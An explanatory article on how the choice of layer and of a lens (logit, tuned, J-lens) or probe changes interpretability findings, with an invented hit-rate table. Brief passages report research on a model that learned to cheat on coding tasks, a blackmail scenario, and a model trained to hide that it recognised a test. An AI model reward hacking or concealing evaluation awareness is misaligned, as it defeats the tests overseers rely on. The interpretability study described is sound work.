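# Choosing which layer of a language model to read, and how the choice changes the result

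## What a layer readout is and why layers disagree

Interpretability research tries to work out what a language model computes between its input and its output. Much of it relies on readouts, in which a researcher takes the vector of numbers that the model holds at one layer, for one piece of the text, and turns it into something a person can read, such as a ranked list of words or a score for a concept. Models have dozens of layers, and the readout changes from one to the next, often completely. So anyone who reports that a model "has the concept of X in mind" at some point in a text has also chosen a layer, a range of layers, or a rule for choosing one, and that choice can determine the finding.

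### Layers, positions and the residual stream

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Models differ in how they split text. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). Each token becomes a vector, usually of several thousand numbers, which then passes through a stack of layers. Inside a layer, a component called attention brings in information only from the same and earlier positions in the text, and a second component, the multilayer perceptron, processes what is already at the position.

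The layers add to the vector. They do not replace it. If h_l is the vector at layer l and F_l is what that layer computes, then

`h_(l+1) = h_l + F_l(h_l)`

This running vector is the residual stream, and there is one for every token position. After the last layer, the model normalises it and multiplies it by a fixed unembedding matrix, W_U, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The result is a score for every token, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities for the next token. The model does this at every position, including those in the prompt.

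The meaning of the residual stream is fairly clear at the bottom, where it holds little more than the identity of the current token, and at the top, where it holds the prediction of the next one. The layers in between have no ready-made interpretation. There are also many vectors to choose from. Twelve tokens of text in a model with 34 layers give 408, and a tool applied to any of them will produce a readout.

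### The logit lens, the tuned lens, the J-lens and the linear probe

The logit lens, which an anonymous blog post introduced in 2020, simply pretends that the model is finished. It takes the residual stream at layer l and applies the final normalisation and the unembedding straight away:

`logit lens(h_l) = softmax(W_U norm(h_l))`

Each layer only adds to the stream, so the final vector equals h_l plus the later layers' contributions. The logit lens sets those contributions to zero, which gives the prediction the model would make if it stopped at layer l.

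The logit lens works reasonably well for GPT-2 but much less well for the other open models that Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) tested in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top-ranked token in more than half the layers was often the input token rather than a plausible continuation. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens favoured some tokens over others by 4 to 5 bits in most layers. By the same measure, a small Pythia model differed from a very large one by only 0.0068 bits.

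One reason they give is that the later layers may add something far from zero on average, so leaving it out produces a vector unlike those the unembedding normally receives. The other is that the coordinates drift between layers. When they compared which directions of the residual stream vary together at different layers, the patterns were less similar the further apart the layers were, often with a sharp change at the end of the network. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the logit lens as informative in roughly the final third of a network but often producing gibberish in the early layers, where the stream may hold information, such as position, that the unembedding cannot express.

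The tuned lens is the repair that Belrose and colleagues proposed. For each layer they train a matrix A_l and an offset b_l that translate the vector before the unembedding sees it:

`tuned lens(h_l) = logit lens(A_l h_l + b_l)`

The training target is the model's own final output, so training needs no labels. The tuned lens predicts that output much better than the logit lens does at every depth. The gain can disappear on other material. *LatentLens* (2026), a study of how language models process image tokens, compared the two lenses on four model pairs by the share of readouts that were interpretable. The tuned lens had a larger share on one pair, by 1.8 percentage points, and a smaller share on the other three.

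The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, also puts a matrix between the layer and the unembedding, but it gets the matrix by measuring how changes at that layer affect the final residual stream. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), of the AI company Anthropic, introduced the lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A small change to the residual stream at layer l and position t travels through the remaining layers and shifts the final residual stream at that position and every later one. If the change is small enough, the relation is linear, and a matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian, describes it. Each entry gives how far one component of the final vector moves per unit of change in one component of the earlier vector.

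On a single prompt, that matrix mixes up what a direction generally disposes the model to say with the use that the model happens to be making of it there. Gurnee and colleagues keep the general part by averaging over source positions t, over present and later positions t', and over a thousand prompts:

`J_l = average of ∂h_(final, t') / ∂h_(l, t), for t' ≥ t`

`J-lens(h_l) = softmax(W_U norm(J_l h_l))`

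Replacing J_l with the identity matrix gives the logit lens. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Anthropic model used in most of their experiments, the J-lens's inventors measure the effect on the second-to-last layer because including the last one sometimes made the readouts noisier. The J-lens lists words that the vector, on average across contexts, pushes the model towards saying now or later. The list is not a prediction of the next token, and at most layers the J-lens predicts that token less accurately than the other two lenses do, which its inventors consider an advantage.

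Their reason is that the tuned lens is trained to match the final output, so it tends to skip ahead to that output and push the intermediate steps down the list. They also found that in about the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, the trained matrix A_l does almost nothing. The whole advantage over the logit lens there comes from the offset b_l, which is the same for every input. A better prediction in those layers therefore need not reflect anything about the particular prompt. This casts doubt, at least for the earliest layers of this model, on the claim in *Agentic Large Language Models* that the tuned lens shows that factual information often emerges much earlier than the logit lens suggests.

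A linear probe scores h_l for a single concept, without using the vocabulary as the methods above do. The score is a weighted sum of the components of h_l. A researcher trains the weights on labelled examples, such as passages in Spanish and passages in other languages. The drawback, according to course notes from Bau Lab, an interpretability group, is that every probe needs a predefined set of labels. A probe can also pick up information that the model encodes but never uses. Researchers can train a probe at any layer, so they still have to choose which layer to report.

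| Tool | What happens to the layer's vector | What the tool needs beforehand | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Straight to the unembedding | Nothing | No |
| Tuned lens | Trained matrix and offset, then the unembedding | About 66 million tokens of text per model in the recipe of Belrose and colleagues | No |
| J-lens | Averaged Jacobian, then the unembedding | 128,000 tokens of text in the recipe of Gurnee and colleagues, plus the model's gradients | No |
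| Linear probe | Weighted sum, giving one score | Labelled examples for each concept | Yes |

### One token position, several answers

Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to focus on evaluating 3² − 2 while copying an unrelated sentence, "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". They then applied the J-lens at a single position in the copy, the fragment "ook" in "crookedly".

In the earlier readable layers, "arithmetic" and "math" are at the top of the list. In later layers, "nine" appears there, which is 3². Later still, "seven", the answer, appears with "answer" and "equals" nearby. In the last few layers, "edly", the piece of text that the model has to write next, replaces all of these at the top of the list.

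A researcher who read only one of the earlier layers would report that the model registers the kind of task but has no result, while one who read only the last layers would report that the model is copying a sentence about a painting, with no sign of a sum. Both would be right about the layers they read, even though they were describing the same model at the same instant. The numbers are also unlikely to have appeared by chance, because over many trials of this kind, the target almost never showed up when the prompt didn't instruct the model to think about it.

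The result also depends on the tool used to read the layer. On the mental-arithmetic prompt, the logit lens also shows "nine" and then "seven", but it does not show "arithmetic" and "math" in the layers below. The tuned lens shows "nine" in some layers, but lower in the ranking, because predictions of the upcoming output fill the higher ranks.

### Why the layers disagree

Layers disagree partly because they run one after another, so a later layer can hold a result that did not exist earlier. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", which requires computing 21, then 42, then 49. They number layers by percentage of depth, so layer 50 is halfway through a model of any size. All three values are missing from the J-lens readouts through roughly the first third of the network. They then climb the ranking together and separate at around layer 71, where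 21 reaches first place. The value 42 reaches first place about eight layers later, and 49 only in the final layers. A study would therefore be too early if it looked for 49 at layer 71, and too late if it looked for 21 in the final layers.

This fits a rough division of the model by depth. Early layers are still close to the input. Middle layers carry intermediate results and descriptions of the situation. Gurnee and colleagues place these between about 38% and 92% of depth in Sonnet 4.5, and the discussion of fixed bands covers their evidence. The last layers carry the output the model is about to produce. The boundaries are less sharp in some models than in others.

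Layers can also appear to disagree because of the tool used to read them. A readout can be empty because the content is absent or because the lens cannot decode it at that depth, and the readout alone does not show which. *J-Space* (2026), an explainer on the AI platform Hugging Face, compares the two lenses on Gemma-3-4b, a small open model with 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". Under the J-lens, "spiders" appears at layer 21 and ranks first from layer 22 to layer 24. Under the logit lens, the lower layers give bland continuations such as "been" and "not", and "spider" appears only after layer 26. Both lenses read the same vector at layer 22, so the absence of "spider" from the logit lens readout there reflects a limit of that lens.

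That is a single illustrative prompt, but a larger comparison supports the same conclusion. Gurnee and colleagues assembled six sets of prompts for which they knew the unspoken intermediate step in advance. The J-lens recovered more of those steps than the logit lens on every set, by a modest margin on two sets and a substantial one on the other four.

The J-lens has the same problem at earlier layers. Its readouts in the first third of the network are mostly noise. Its inventors say they do not know why, and their data fit two explanations: those layers may hold nothing that the model could put into words, or an averaged Jacobian may be too crude an approximation across so many layers.

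### What a missing token does not show

A token's absence from the readout at one layer is weak evidence that the model lacks the information. The token may appear a few layers later or at an earlier layer, or a different lens may find it in the same vector. It may also rank just below the cutoff. A study that counts only the top ten tokens treats a token ranked 11th the same as one ranked 40,000th.

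Vocabulary also limits what the three lenses can show, because they all rank single tokens and many concepts have no single-token name. In a scenario where Sonnet 4.5 reads material it could use for blackmail, the J-lens lists "black" because the tokenizer splits "blackmail" in two. When the unstated step in a question is photosynthesis, the closest token it lists is "phot". A program that searches the lists for the full word would find no match in either case.

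A model can plainly use information that appears nowhere in the readout lists, which makes it hard to argue from absence. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages with lines of a fixed width and asked it to continue them. It broke its lines at about the right column, which requires some running measure of line length, yet in their worked example no number tokens appeared at the top of the J-lens readouts anywhere in the prompt. When they asked how long the line was in the same passage, number tokens appeared at twenty positions and the model answered 46. Across eleven passages, the readouts contained almost no counts when the model was only wrapping lines, but many when a question called for the count. A study that read only the first condition and concluded that the model does not keep track of line length would have been wrong whichever layer it chose.

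Lincroft and colleagues caution, in their description of the logit lens, that information the model relies on later may never appear as a top-ranked token. They also caution that later layers can overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10. A hit is still more informative than a miss, because it shows that the tool could extract the concept from that vector.

Gurnee and colleagues sample 25 evenly spaced layers for their main results. At the fragment "ook", this gives 25 ranked lists for a single position in a sentence. The top entry is the name of the task in some lists, a number in others, and the end of an adverb in the lists from the last layers. Researchers have to decide which of these lists to report.

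## Three rules for choosing a layer, applied to one table

To compare two concepts, a researcher needs a rule that turns each concept's readouts from many layers into one score. Most rules in use are versions of three basic ones. Two researchers can correctly apply different rules to the same data and rank the concepts in opposite orders.

### Fixed in advance, best in a band, or chosen by content

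A fixed-layer readout uses a layer that the researcher chooses before seeing the results, such as one in the middle of the network or one that an earlier paper used. This prevents the results from influencing the choice, but a readout from a badly chosen layer can miss the concept entirely.

The band average is a variant of this. The researcher chooses a range of layers in advance, scores the concept at each one and takes the mean, so no layer can be favored after the results are known. The score is often hit@k, which is 1 if the target token is among the k highest-ranked tokens of a readout and 0 otherwise. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) take hit@100 for an entity that a prompt implies but never names, subtract hit@100 for an unrelated control entity, and average the difference over a band they committed to in writing before running the tests.

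A best-over-band readout also uses a band of layers that the researcher names in advance, but a prompt counts as a hit if the target is among the top k tokens at any layer in the band. That layer can differ from prompt to prompt. Gurnee and colleagues scored their comparison of the lenses this way, counting an unspoken intermediate step as recovered if it reached the top k at any layer. A study that reports ranks instead of hits can use the best rank over the band.

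A content-selected readout comes from a layer that the researcher picks after looking at what the readouts contain. The number of readouts that share one choice matters. A researcher can pick a layer for each concept, for each prompt, or once for a whole prompt set, and readers can't tell which if the methods section mentions only "the best layer".

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) studies how a model builds up the direction that a probe reads. For each of four concepts, the researchers find the layer where the average probe score on positive examples rises most steeply, which they call the belief layer. They look for the steepest rise because a probe can also work well at layers that carry the concept but did nothing to form it.

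In one illustration, Gurnee and colleagues use a separate layer for each panel rather than one layer per prompt. They told two versions of a model not to think about the Golden Gate Bridge while copying a sentence, and each panel shows one version's J-lens list at one of two tokens.

*PoolBench* (2026), a benchmark of ways to combine a passage's token vectors into one, uses the same layer for all 17 of its concepts. The researchers named three candidate layers in advance, one each from the early, middle and late thirds of the model, and kept the one with the highest average AUROC across the concepts. (AUROC is the chance that a probe gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) also uses one layer per prompt set, but chooses it separately for each of six models, so its "best logit-lens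 layer" is a different layer number in each model.

### An invented table

This example is invented, and no real concept would behave so neatly. A researcher runs 100 prompts through a model and reads four layers, at 40%, 55%, 70% and 85% of its depth. Each entry in the table is the number of prompts on which the concept is among the top k tokens.

| | Layer 40 | Layer 55 | Layer 70 | Layer 85 | Different prompts with a hit |
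|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept A | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Concept B | 10 | 10 | 35 | 5 | 60 |
| Control concept | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

The last column shows whether a concept hits on the same prompts at different layers, which the layer counts alone don't show. Concept A hits on the same 30 prompts at every layer. Concept B never hits on the same prompt at two layers, so its counts add up to 60 different prompts. The control concept is unrelated to the prompts and hits by chance on a different 5 at each layer.

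If the researcher had fixed layer 55 in advance, A would have led B by 0.30 to 0.10. Layer 40 would have given the same result, and layer 85 a wider gap, 0.30 to 0.05. But at layer 70, B would have led by 0.35 to 0.30. Fixing the layer in advance keeps the results from influencing the choice, but which concept leads still depends on the layer chosen.

The band average for A is 0.30. For B it is

`(0.10 + 0.10 + 0.35 + 0.05) / 4 = 0.15`

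so A has twice B's score. B's good showing at layer 70 counts for only a quarter of its average, and the other three layers pull it down.

Some studies take a median over the band instead of a mean, which makes the order of the steps matter. The median of B's four hit rates is 0.10. Another method is to take the token's median rank across the four layers for each prompt, then count the prompts where that median is within the top k. B then scores 0.00, because it misses at three or four layers on every prompt, while A still scores 0.30. With a mean of hits, averaging over layers first or prompts first gives the same result.

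If a hit at any layer counts, B rises to 0.60 and A stays at 0.30. The control also rises, from 0.05 to 0.20, because it has four chances per prompt instead of one. B is still well above the control, by 0.40. A is now only 0.10 above it, down from 0.25 at every single layer, although none of A's hits has changed. The discussion of best-over-band readouts covers how fast chance hits build up.

### Who shares the chosen layer

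Content selection gives three further answers, depending on the unit.

If the researcher chooses one layer per concept, they read B at layer 70, where its hit rate is 0.35. A's hit rate is 0.30 at every layer, so B leads. Unlike the 0.60 above, 0.35 is B's hit rate at an actual layer. If the researcher instead applied the steepest-rise rule from *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* to these hit rates, they would still choose layer 70 for B, after the jump from 0.10 to 0.35. They would have no layer to choose for A, because its hit rate never rises.

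With one layer per prompt, the researcher picks whichever layer shows B for each of the 100 prompts. B scores 0.60, the same as its best-over-band score. The write-up may look different because it can show a single layer for each prompt, but B still had four chances to appear, so the control needs four as well. If the researcher reads the control only at the layers picked for B, it will hit on about 5 prompts, assuming its hits are unrelated to B's. B then appears to beat chance by 0.60 to 0.05, when the like-for-like comparison is 0.60 to 0.20. Choosing each prompt's layer without regard to B, such as by taking the one with the most readable list, avoids this advantage. If the choices fall equally often on the four layers and are unrelated to B's hits, B scores about 0.15, as in the band average.

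When a researcher uses one layer for the whole prompt set, the result depends on which other concepts are being scored. If A and B are the only ones, their average hit rates at the four layers are 0.20, 0.20, 0.325 and 0.175, so the researcher chooses layer 70, where B leads. Suppose the researcher also scores eight more concepts, each of which hits on 50 prompts at layer 40 and on 20 at every other layer. The averages over all ten are then 0.44, 0.20, 0.225 and 0.195, so the researcher uses layer 40 for every concept, and A leads there by 0.30 to 0.10. The order of A and B reverses even though their own hit rates at each layer and the selection procedure stay the same.

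A benchmark that needs one layer for all its concepts can't avoid this, but its designers can check whether the choice of layer matters. *PoolBench* correlates the per-concept scores between every pair of candidate layers and reports that the ranking of the pooling methods is stable across those layers. In the invented table, the same check would have exposed the problem, because A and B swap ranks between layers 40 and 70.

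### Which claim each number supports

These scores are all calculated correctly, but they measure different things. Problems arise when a paper computes one score but words its conclusion as if it had computed another.

| Rule | A | B | Control | Claim that the scores support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed layer 55 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 | A is present more often at this depth |
| Fixed layer 70 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.05 | B is present more often at this depth |
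| Band average | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 | A is more persistent across depth |
| Median rank on each prompt | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.00 | A persists across depth on the same prompts |
| Any layer, or one layer per prompt for each concept | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.20 | B is present somewhere on more prompts |
| One layer per concept | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.05 | B is stronger when each concept is at its own best depth |
| One layer for ten concepts | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 | A is present more often at the depth that suits the set |

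"Present somewhere" is the weakest claim about any one prompt, since a single layer can satisfy it. It is the right claim for a researcher who wants to know whether the model ever represents the concept on the way to its answer. B's 0.60 does not show that the model represents B across layers on most prompts, because B was visible at only one of the four layers on each prompt counted in that figure.

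The band average fits a claim about persistence better, but it can't prove one. A concept that hit on 60 prompts at layer 70 and on none at any other layer would have the same 0.15 average as B. To tell the two apart, a study has to show the layer curve or count how many layers hit on each prompt. The prompt-by-prompt median helps distinguish them, but it misses a concept that is clearly visible for only a short stretch of layers.

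The scores at each concept's best depth show that B's highest hit rate is above A's, but they don't show that the model keeps B at layer 70. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026), a paper about extracting concept directions with probes, objects to that inference because the layer where a probe works best may only be the one where the positive and negative example sentences differ most in surface form. It describes layer selection in probing as often ad hoc, with studies using the final layer or sweeping a range and reporting the best. The paper's method chooses the layer based on when the concept's direction settles down. This is still a content-selected readout, but the selection does not reward a high score.

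### When the rules agree

The rules disagree in the table because B's hit rate changes so much with depth. Real curves can be far flatter. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compared the layer used throughout the study with the best layer of a sweep, in three models (LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma) and for three concepts (truthfulness, sentiment and a label on questions from the PopQA dataset). From three-eighths of the depth upwards, the AUROC for each model and concept varied by at most 0.04 between layers.

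Averaged over the three concepts, the study's layer in Qwen scored 0.957 and the best layer scored 0.960. In Gemma, the scores were 0.960 and 0.962. In LLaMA, the study's layer, layer 14, had the best average, but another layer scored 0.006 higher for PopQA. The layer with the best average is therefore not always the best for every concept. The difference is too small to matter here, because 0.006 was the largest gap for any concept in any model, and the 95% intervals for the study's layer and the best layer overlapped in every case.

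A reader of this study can ignore the choice between a fixed layer and the best one, at least above three-eighths of the depth. Concept A in the invented table is a similar case because it scores 0.30 under every rule. But the averages in Qwen and Gemma are close to the maximum of 1, which leaves the layers little room to differ, so their agreement doesn't show that layers would also agree on a concept that is harder to read.

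### Several rules in one paper

A paper can reasonably use more than one rule if it asks more than one question. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* asks a great many, and it contains nearly every rule described above. These are some of them, with layers as percentages of depth:

| Question | How the layers enter the score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does the J-lens rank possible answers in the order that the model itself does? | Three chosen layers, with a separate correlation for each | Usually a high correlation, which rises towards the end of the band |
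| Does the readout show whether the model will repeat its last choice or switch? | Median over layers 38–79 | Words for the strategy that the situation calls for |
| What fills the readouts while the model narrates its stream of consciousness? | Share of all layer-position slots in layers 38–54 with the word in the top ten | "thinking" 58%, "thoughts" 23%, "feeling" 17%, "conscious" 7% |
| Can an instruction bring a concept into the readouts during copying? | First place at any layer and any position | On a substantial share of trials, against almost none without the instruction |
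| Does a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks show words such as "fake" and "trick"? | Top-ten hits, summed over the middle layers | Strong activation, against essentially none in the baseline model |

Most of these rules suit their questions. The correlation at three layers shows a trend with depth that an average would have hidden. A word with a high median rank must rank at least that high in about half of the layers, so a chance result at one layer isn't enough. Counting a hit at any layer and position is very lenient, but the question was only whether an instruction can make the concept appear at all. The concept had just as many chances to appear in the trials without the instruction, so those trials provide a baseline, as the control concept does in the invented table.

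The share of slots is harder to interpret because it averages over positions as well as layers. A share of 58% for "thinking" could mean that the word is in the top ten at every position in 58% of the layers, or at 58% of the positions in every layer. The share therefore shows that the word is common in that part of the model, but not how many layers it stays in the top ten.

In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues applied two rules to the same data. They gave the model lists of unrelated words and counted, at each comma, how many of the listed words were among the top 25 tokens. When they took each word's best rank over layers 38–92, about six of the words read so far made the top 25. At layer 79 alone, only one or two did. They conclude that the model can hold more words by keeping different ones at different layers. That is plausible, and the count over the whole band is the right one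 for this claim. But taking the best rank over many layers also gives each word more chances to reach the top 25, which would raise the count somewhat by itself. Quoting "six concepts at a time" without mentioning the band wrongly implies that all six were present at the same layer.

The Golden Gate Bridge figure also uses two rules. Its example panels, each read at its own layer, show the word "damn" in the readout of the post-trained model, the version trained as an assistant. The panels are only illustrations. The evidence comes from a count across 40 concepts, in which a word counted if it reached the top five at any token of the copied sentence, in layers 38 to 92. When the instruction was not to think of the concept, "damn" appeared on 82% of trials in the post-trained model and 30% in the base model. When the instruction was to think of it, "damn" never appeared in either model. Every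 condition in the count used the same layers and gave a word the same number of chances to appear, so the choice of layer in the panels doesn't affect the comparison.

The bands are less consistent. Several of the scores that Gurnee and colleagues report use the whole middle range, layers 38 to 92, but the median in the repeat-or-switch experiment stops at layer 79, and an average in another experiment stops at 83. Neither caption gives a reason. The stream-of-consciousness experiment uses a narrower band because it matches the layers on which they intervened, and interventions on later layers tended to make the model's answers incoherent. Stopping early may well have been sensible in the other two cases, since the last layers tend to represent the next output token. But a reader cannot tell from the figures whether the researchers chose where to stop before or after seeing the results.

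Researchers sometimes choose a single layer for reasons unrelated to the concept. In a test of automated auditing, Gurnee and colleagues gave an AI agent J-lens readouts from layer 71 only, because an earlier study had used that layer with a different tool and they wanted a fair comparison. They warned the agent about noise at single layers and advised it to trust an idea more if it appeared at several layers or several nearby positions. Because the agent had readouts only from layer 71, it could check nearby positions but not other layers.

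## Fixing the layer or band before looking

A researcher can fix a band by following a rule of thumb about depth, following an earlier paper, or measuring how the lens behaves at every depth on ordinary text unrelated to the experiment. Gurnee and colleagues used the third method to choose their band for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from about 38% to 92% of depth. Other researchers have since used that band or repeated the procedure on other models, so it matters a lot how reliable those two numbers are.

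### Where the 38–92% band comes from

Gurnee and colleagues looked for a middle region that behaves like neither the input end nor the output end of the network. They used five measures, none of which requires naming a concept to look for.

They began by comparing the lens with itself at different layers. At each layer, the J-lens assigns every token in the vocabulary a direction in the residual stream. Two layers are similar if they arrange these directions in the same way, so that tokens close together at one layer are also close together at the other. The measure of this is centered kernel alignment, or CKA. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, use it for the same purpose and write it out. If X_l is a table of the directions at layer l, with one row per token and the average row subtracted, then

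`CKA(l, k) = ||X_l^T X_k||² / (||X_l^T X_l|| × ||X_k^T X_k||)`

where the double bars stand for the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The value is 1 if the two layers arrange the tokens identically, apart from rotation and scale, and 0 if the arrangements have nothing in common.

In Sonnet 4.5, a grid of these values for every pair of layers shows three blocks: roughly the first third of the model, a long middle and a small group at the end. Layers within a block resemble each other much more than they resemble layers in other blocks. Gurnee and colleagues warn that the change between blocks is more gradual in some models, with smaller blocks inside the large ones, and that sampling only some layers makes the edges look sharper than they are.

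Next-token accuracy is the share of text positions at which the model's top prediction for the next token is among the lens's top k tokens. It is near zero through most of the early layers, rises slowly through the middle layers and jumps in the last few. Gurnee and colleagues end the band at this jump, because from there on the lens mostly shows the token the model is about to output.

Excess kurtosis describes whether a few tokens stand out from the rest. The lens gives every token a score at one position and layer, and

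`excess kurtosis = average of ((score − mean) / standard deviation)⁴ − 3`

This measure is 0 for scores that follow a bell curve and large if a handful of tokens score far above the rest. In Sonnet 4.5 it stays near 0 through the first third of the layers, as it would for random scores, then rises, and falls again in the last few layers.

Persistence across positions, or autocorrelation, measures how much the top token at one position is still favored a few positions later, compared with the same readouts in shuffled order. A topic such as arithmetic can last for a whole sentence, while a prediction of the next token changes with every token. Persistence is near the shuffled level in the early layers, rises sharply at about the same depth as the other measures, and falls again in the final layers.

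Effective dimensionality is the fraction of the residual stream's dimensions needed to account for a given share of the variation among the token directions. It is small in the early layers, so the directions for the entire vocabulary lie in a narrow part of the space. It rises steeply about a third of the way through the layers, and again, less steeply, near the output.

### How firm the two ends are

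The five measures change at similar depths, and Gurnee and colleagues place the ends of the band there. They give no numerical threshold that a curve has to cross. They sampled 25 layers, about four percentage points of depth apart, so the ends can't be more exact than that. The band contains 14 of these layers.

They call their judgment about the upper end "somewhat post-hoc" and say they have no principled definition of what separates a layer that holds intermediate results from one that prepares the output. The model's next-token prediction also sometimes appears in the middle layers.

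The lower end has a different problem. All five measures come from the averaged Jacobian, which may be too crude for the early layers. If so, accuracy, kurtosis, persistence and dimensionality could all be low there, whatever the model was doing. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among five independent measurements would be. Gurnee and colleagues raise this objection, and they tested whether anything in the model changes at layer 38 without using the lens.

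### The mixed-embedding experiment

They gave the model a word that was partly one country and partly another. A model begins with a stored vector for each token, its embedding. In a sentence such as "My sister has always wanted to visit", followed by a country, they replaced the country's embedding with a blend:

`(1 − α) × embedding of country B + α × embedding of country A`

They used 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences. For each combination they moved α from 0 to 1 in steps and recorded the residual stream at the blended word in every layer. They then measured how far the vector had travelled along the straight line from pure B to pure A. If h(α) is the vector at a given layer, that share is

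`share(α) = (h(α) − h(0)) · (h(1) − h(0)) / |h(1) − h(0)|²`

By construction, it is 0 for pure B and 1 for pure A.

In the early layers, the share follows the blend roughly in proportion, so an input that is 30% country A gives a vector about 30% of the way along. From around layer 38, the vector is close to one end or the other and switches abruptly at some threshold value of α, so the model in effect represents one country rather than a mix. Even at the most ambiguous blend, most individual sentences are near one end rather than in between.

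This is good evidence that layer 38 marks a real change in Sonnet 4.5, since the measurement doesn't involve the J-lens. It is weaker evidence that there is nothing to read before layer 38. When the input was an unblended country, its name began to appear in the J-lens readouts after only a few layers. The model had been given that word and didn't need to infer it, but its appearance shows that the J-lens can read something in the early layers. The experiment also provides no evidence about the upper end of the band.

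### Early content that the J-lens misses

Later work suggests that the J-lens shows little in early layers partly because of how its matrix is computed. The computation works backwards from the end of the network, so errors can accumulate on the way to the early layers. *R-lens* (Blank, Bhatia and Nanda, 2026) keeps the procedure but limits these errors by treating certain quantities, such as the scaling factor in normalization, as constants during the backward pass.

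In their examples, the R-lens shows "Japan" at the word "sushi" in layer 2, but the J-lens does not until layer 14. At "Jordan" in a sentence about Michael Jordan, "basketball" appears in layer 4 with the R-lens and layer 20 with the J-lens. Some concepts never appear with the J-lens. At "Verona", the R-lens ranks "Italy" first at around layer 5, and the J-lens ranks it below 1,000th.

Examples like these could have been picked as the best of many, so the accompanying intervention is more important. On 30 two-step questions, Blank and colleagues removed the direction for the unspoken intermediate word from the first half of the layers and measured the drop in accuracy. In nearly all the models, removing the R-lens direction lowered accuracy more than removing the J-lens direction, so the R-lens found something in those layers that the model used. The R-lens's advantage in reading was absent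 in the smallest model of each of the two architectures they tested, and grew with model size.

They conclude that early layers do contain content that the model could put into words. That seems right for the larger open models they studied, and it makes the same explanation more likely for Sonnet 4.5, which they did not test. It also means that a band depends on the lens as much as on the model. In Qwen3.6-27B, an open model with 64 layers, the CKA grid has two or three blocks with the R-lens and four or five with the J-lens.

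### One layer at two-thirds of depth

*U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) needed a single layer for its method of estimating how likely a model's answer is to be wrong. The method builds directions for four kinds of doubt from the J-lens directions of words such as "ambiguous", and measures how well they match the residual stream at the marker where the model stops reasoning. It then multiplies the result by the average entropy of the model's next-token predictions, a standard measure of how spread out those predictions are.

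They read the layer two-thirds of the way through: layer 40 in Gemma 4, 42 in Qwen3.5 and 27 in Magistral 1.1. They say they fixed the depth to avoid choosing a layer for each model or dataset. To justify it, they cite Gurnee and colleagues, who found that the J-lens works best after the first third of the network and before the last layers. Any layer in that long range would fit the finding, and two-thirds is close to the center of the range.

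Among answers of similar length, the fixed-depth score separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.684 in Gemma 4, 0.710 in Qwen3.5 and 0.683 in Magistral 1.1, averaged over four benchmarks. The best competing method in each model reached 0.662, 0.691 and 0.636. Because the depth was the same everywhere, these leads cannot come from picking a layer for each benchmark.

The choice of layer also affects only half of the score, because the other half, entropy, comes from the model's output. The half that depends on the layer scored 0.663, 0.667 and 0.676 by itself, and those are the figures to compare when the layer changes. An appendix to the paper varies the depth, a check that a study needs if it chooses its layer by a rule of thumb.

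### A band borrowed from another model

In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) borrowed the whole band of layers. They wanted to know whether interpretability tools can detect that a model has recognized a test when it doesn't say so. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it recognized a test, without mentioning this in its reasoning. They used the symbol as a label and checked whether readouts taken before it appeared could predict it.

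Their J-lens scores add up the probability the lens gives to words about evaluation, words about deployment, or unrelated control words. They compute 22 versions and average each over layers 24 to 58, which run from 38% to 92% of the way through the 63 layers the lens covers in this model. As they point out, they took this range from Gurnee and colleagues, so it can't depend on their own labels.

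None of the tools recovered the label reliably. The J-lens result was averaged over 35 layers, so it could have missed a signal confined to a few of them. The paper's other tools make a badly placed band a less likely explanation for the overall failure. Its linear probes used layers chosen with the help of labels, a method covered in the discussion of trained probes. Its Activation Oracles, copies of the model trained to answer questions about a vector, were used at 25%, 50% and 75% of depth. But probes and oracles extract different information from a layer than the J-lens does, so their failure doesn't show how the J-lens would have done with a narrower band.

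### Bands measured separately for each model

Gong and colleagues repeated the measurements for five open models. Their method, Concept Lens, extends lens readouts to concepts of several tokens, such as "black hole". They computed CKA, next-token accuracy, kurtosis, persistence and dimensionality, and set a band for each model before inspecting any results on their main task. The table compares their bands with the layers at 38% to 92% of each model's depth.

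| Model | Layers | Band of Gong and colleagues | As share of depth | 38–92% would give |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 4–29 | 13–91% | 12–29 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 48 | 6–44 | 13–92% | 18–44 |
| Qwen3-14B | 40 | 6–37 | 15–93% | 15–37 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 64 | 8–59 | 13–92% | 24–59 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80 | 34–75 | 43–94% | 30–74 |

The borrowed percentage for the upper end gives the same layer in four of the models and is one layer too early in the fifth. The lower end does not transfer. Four of the bands start at around an eighth of the depth, far earlier than in Sonnet 4.5, and the band for Llama-3.3-70B starts slightly later. A study of Qwen3.6-27B that borrowed the percentages would leave out 16 layers that Gong and colleagues include.

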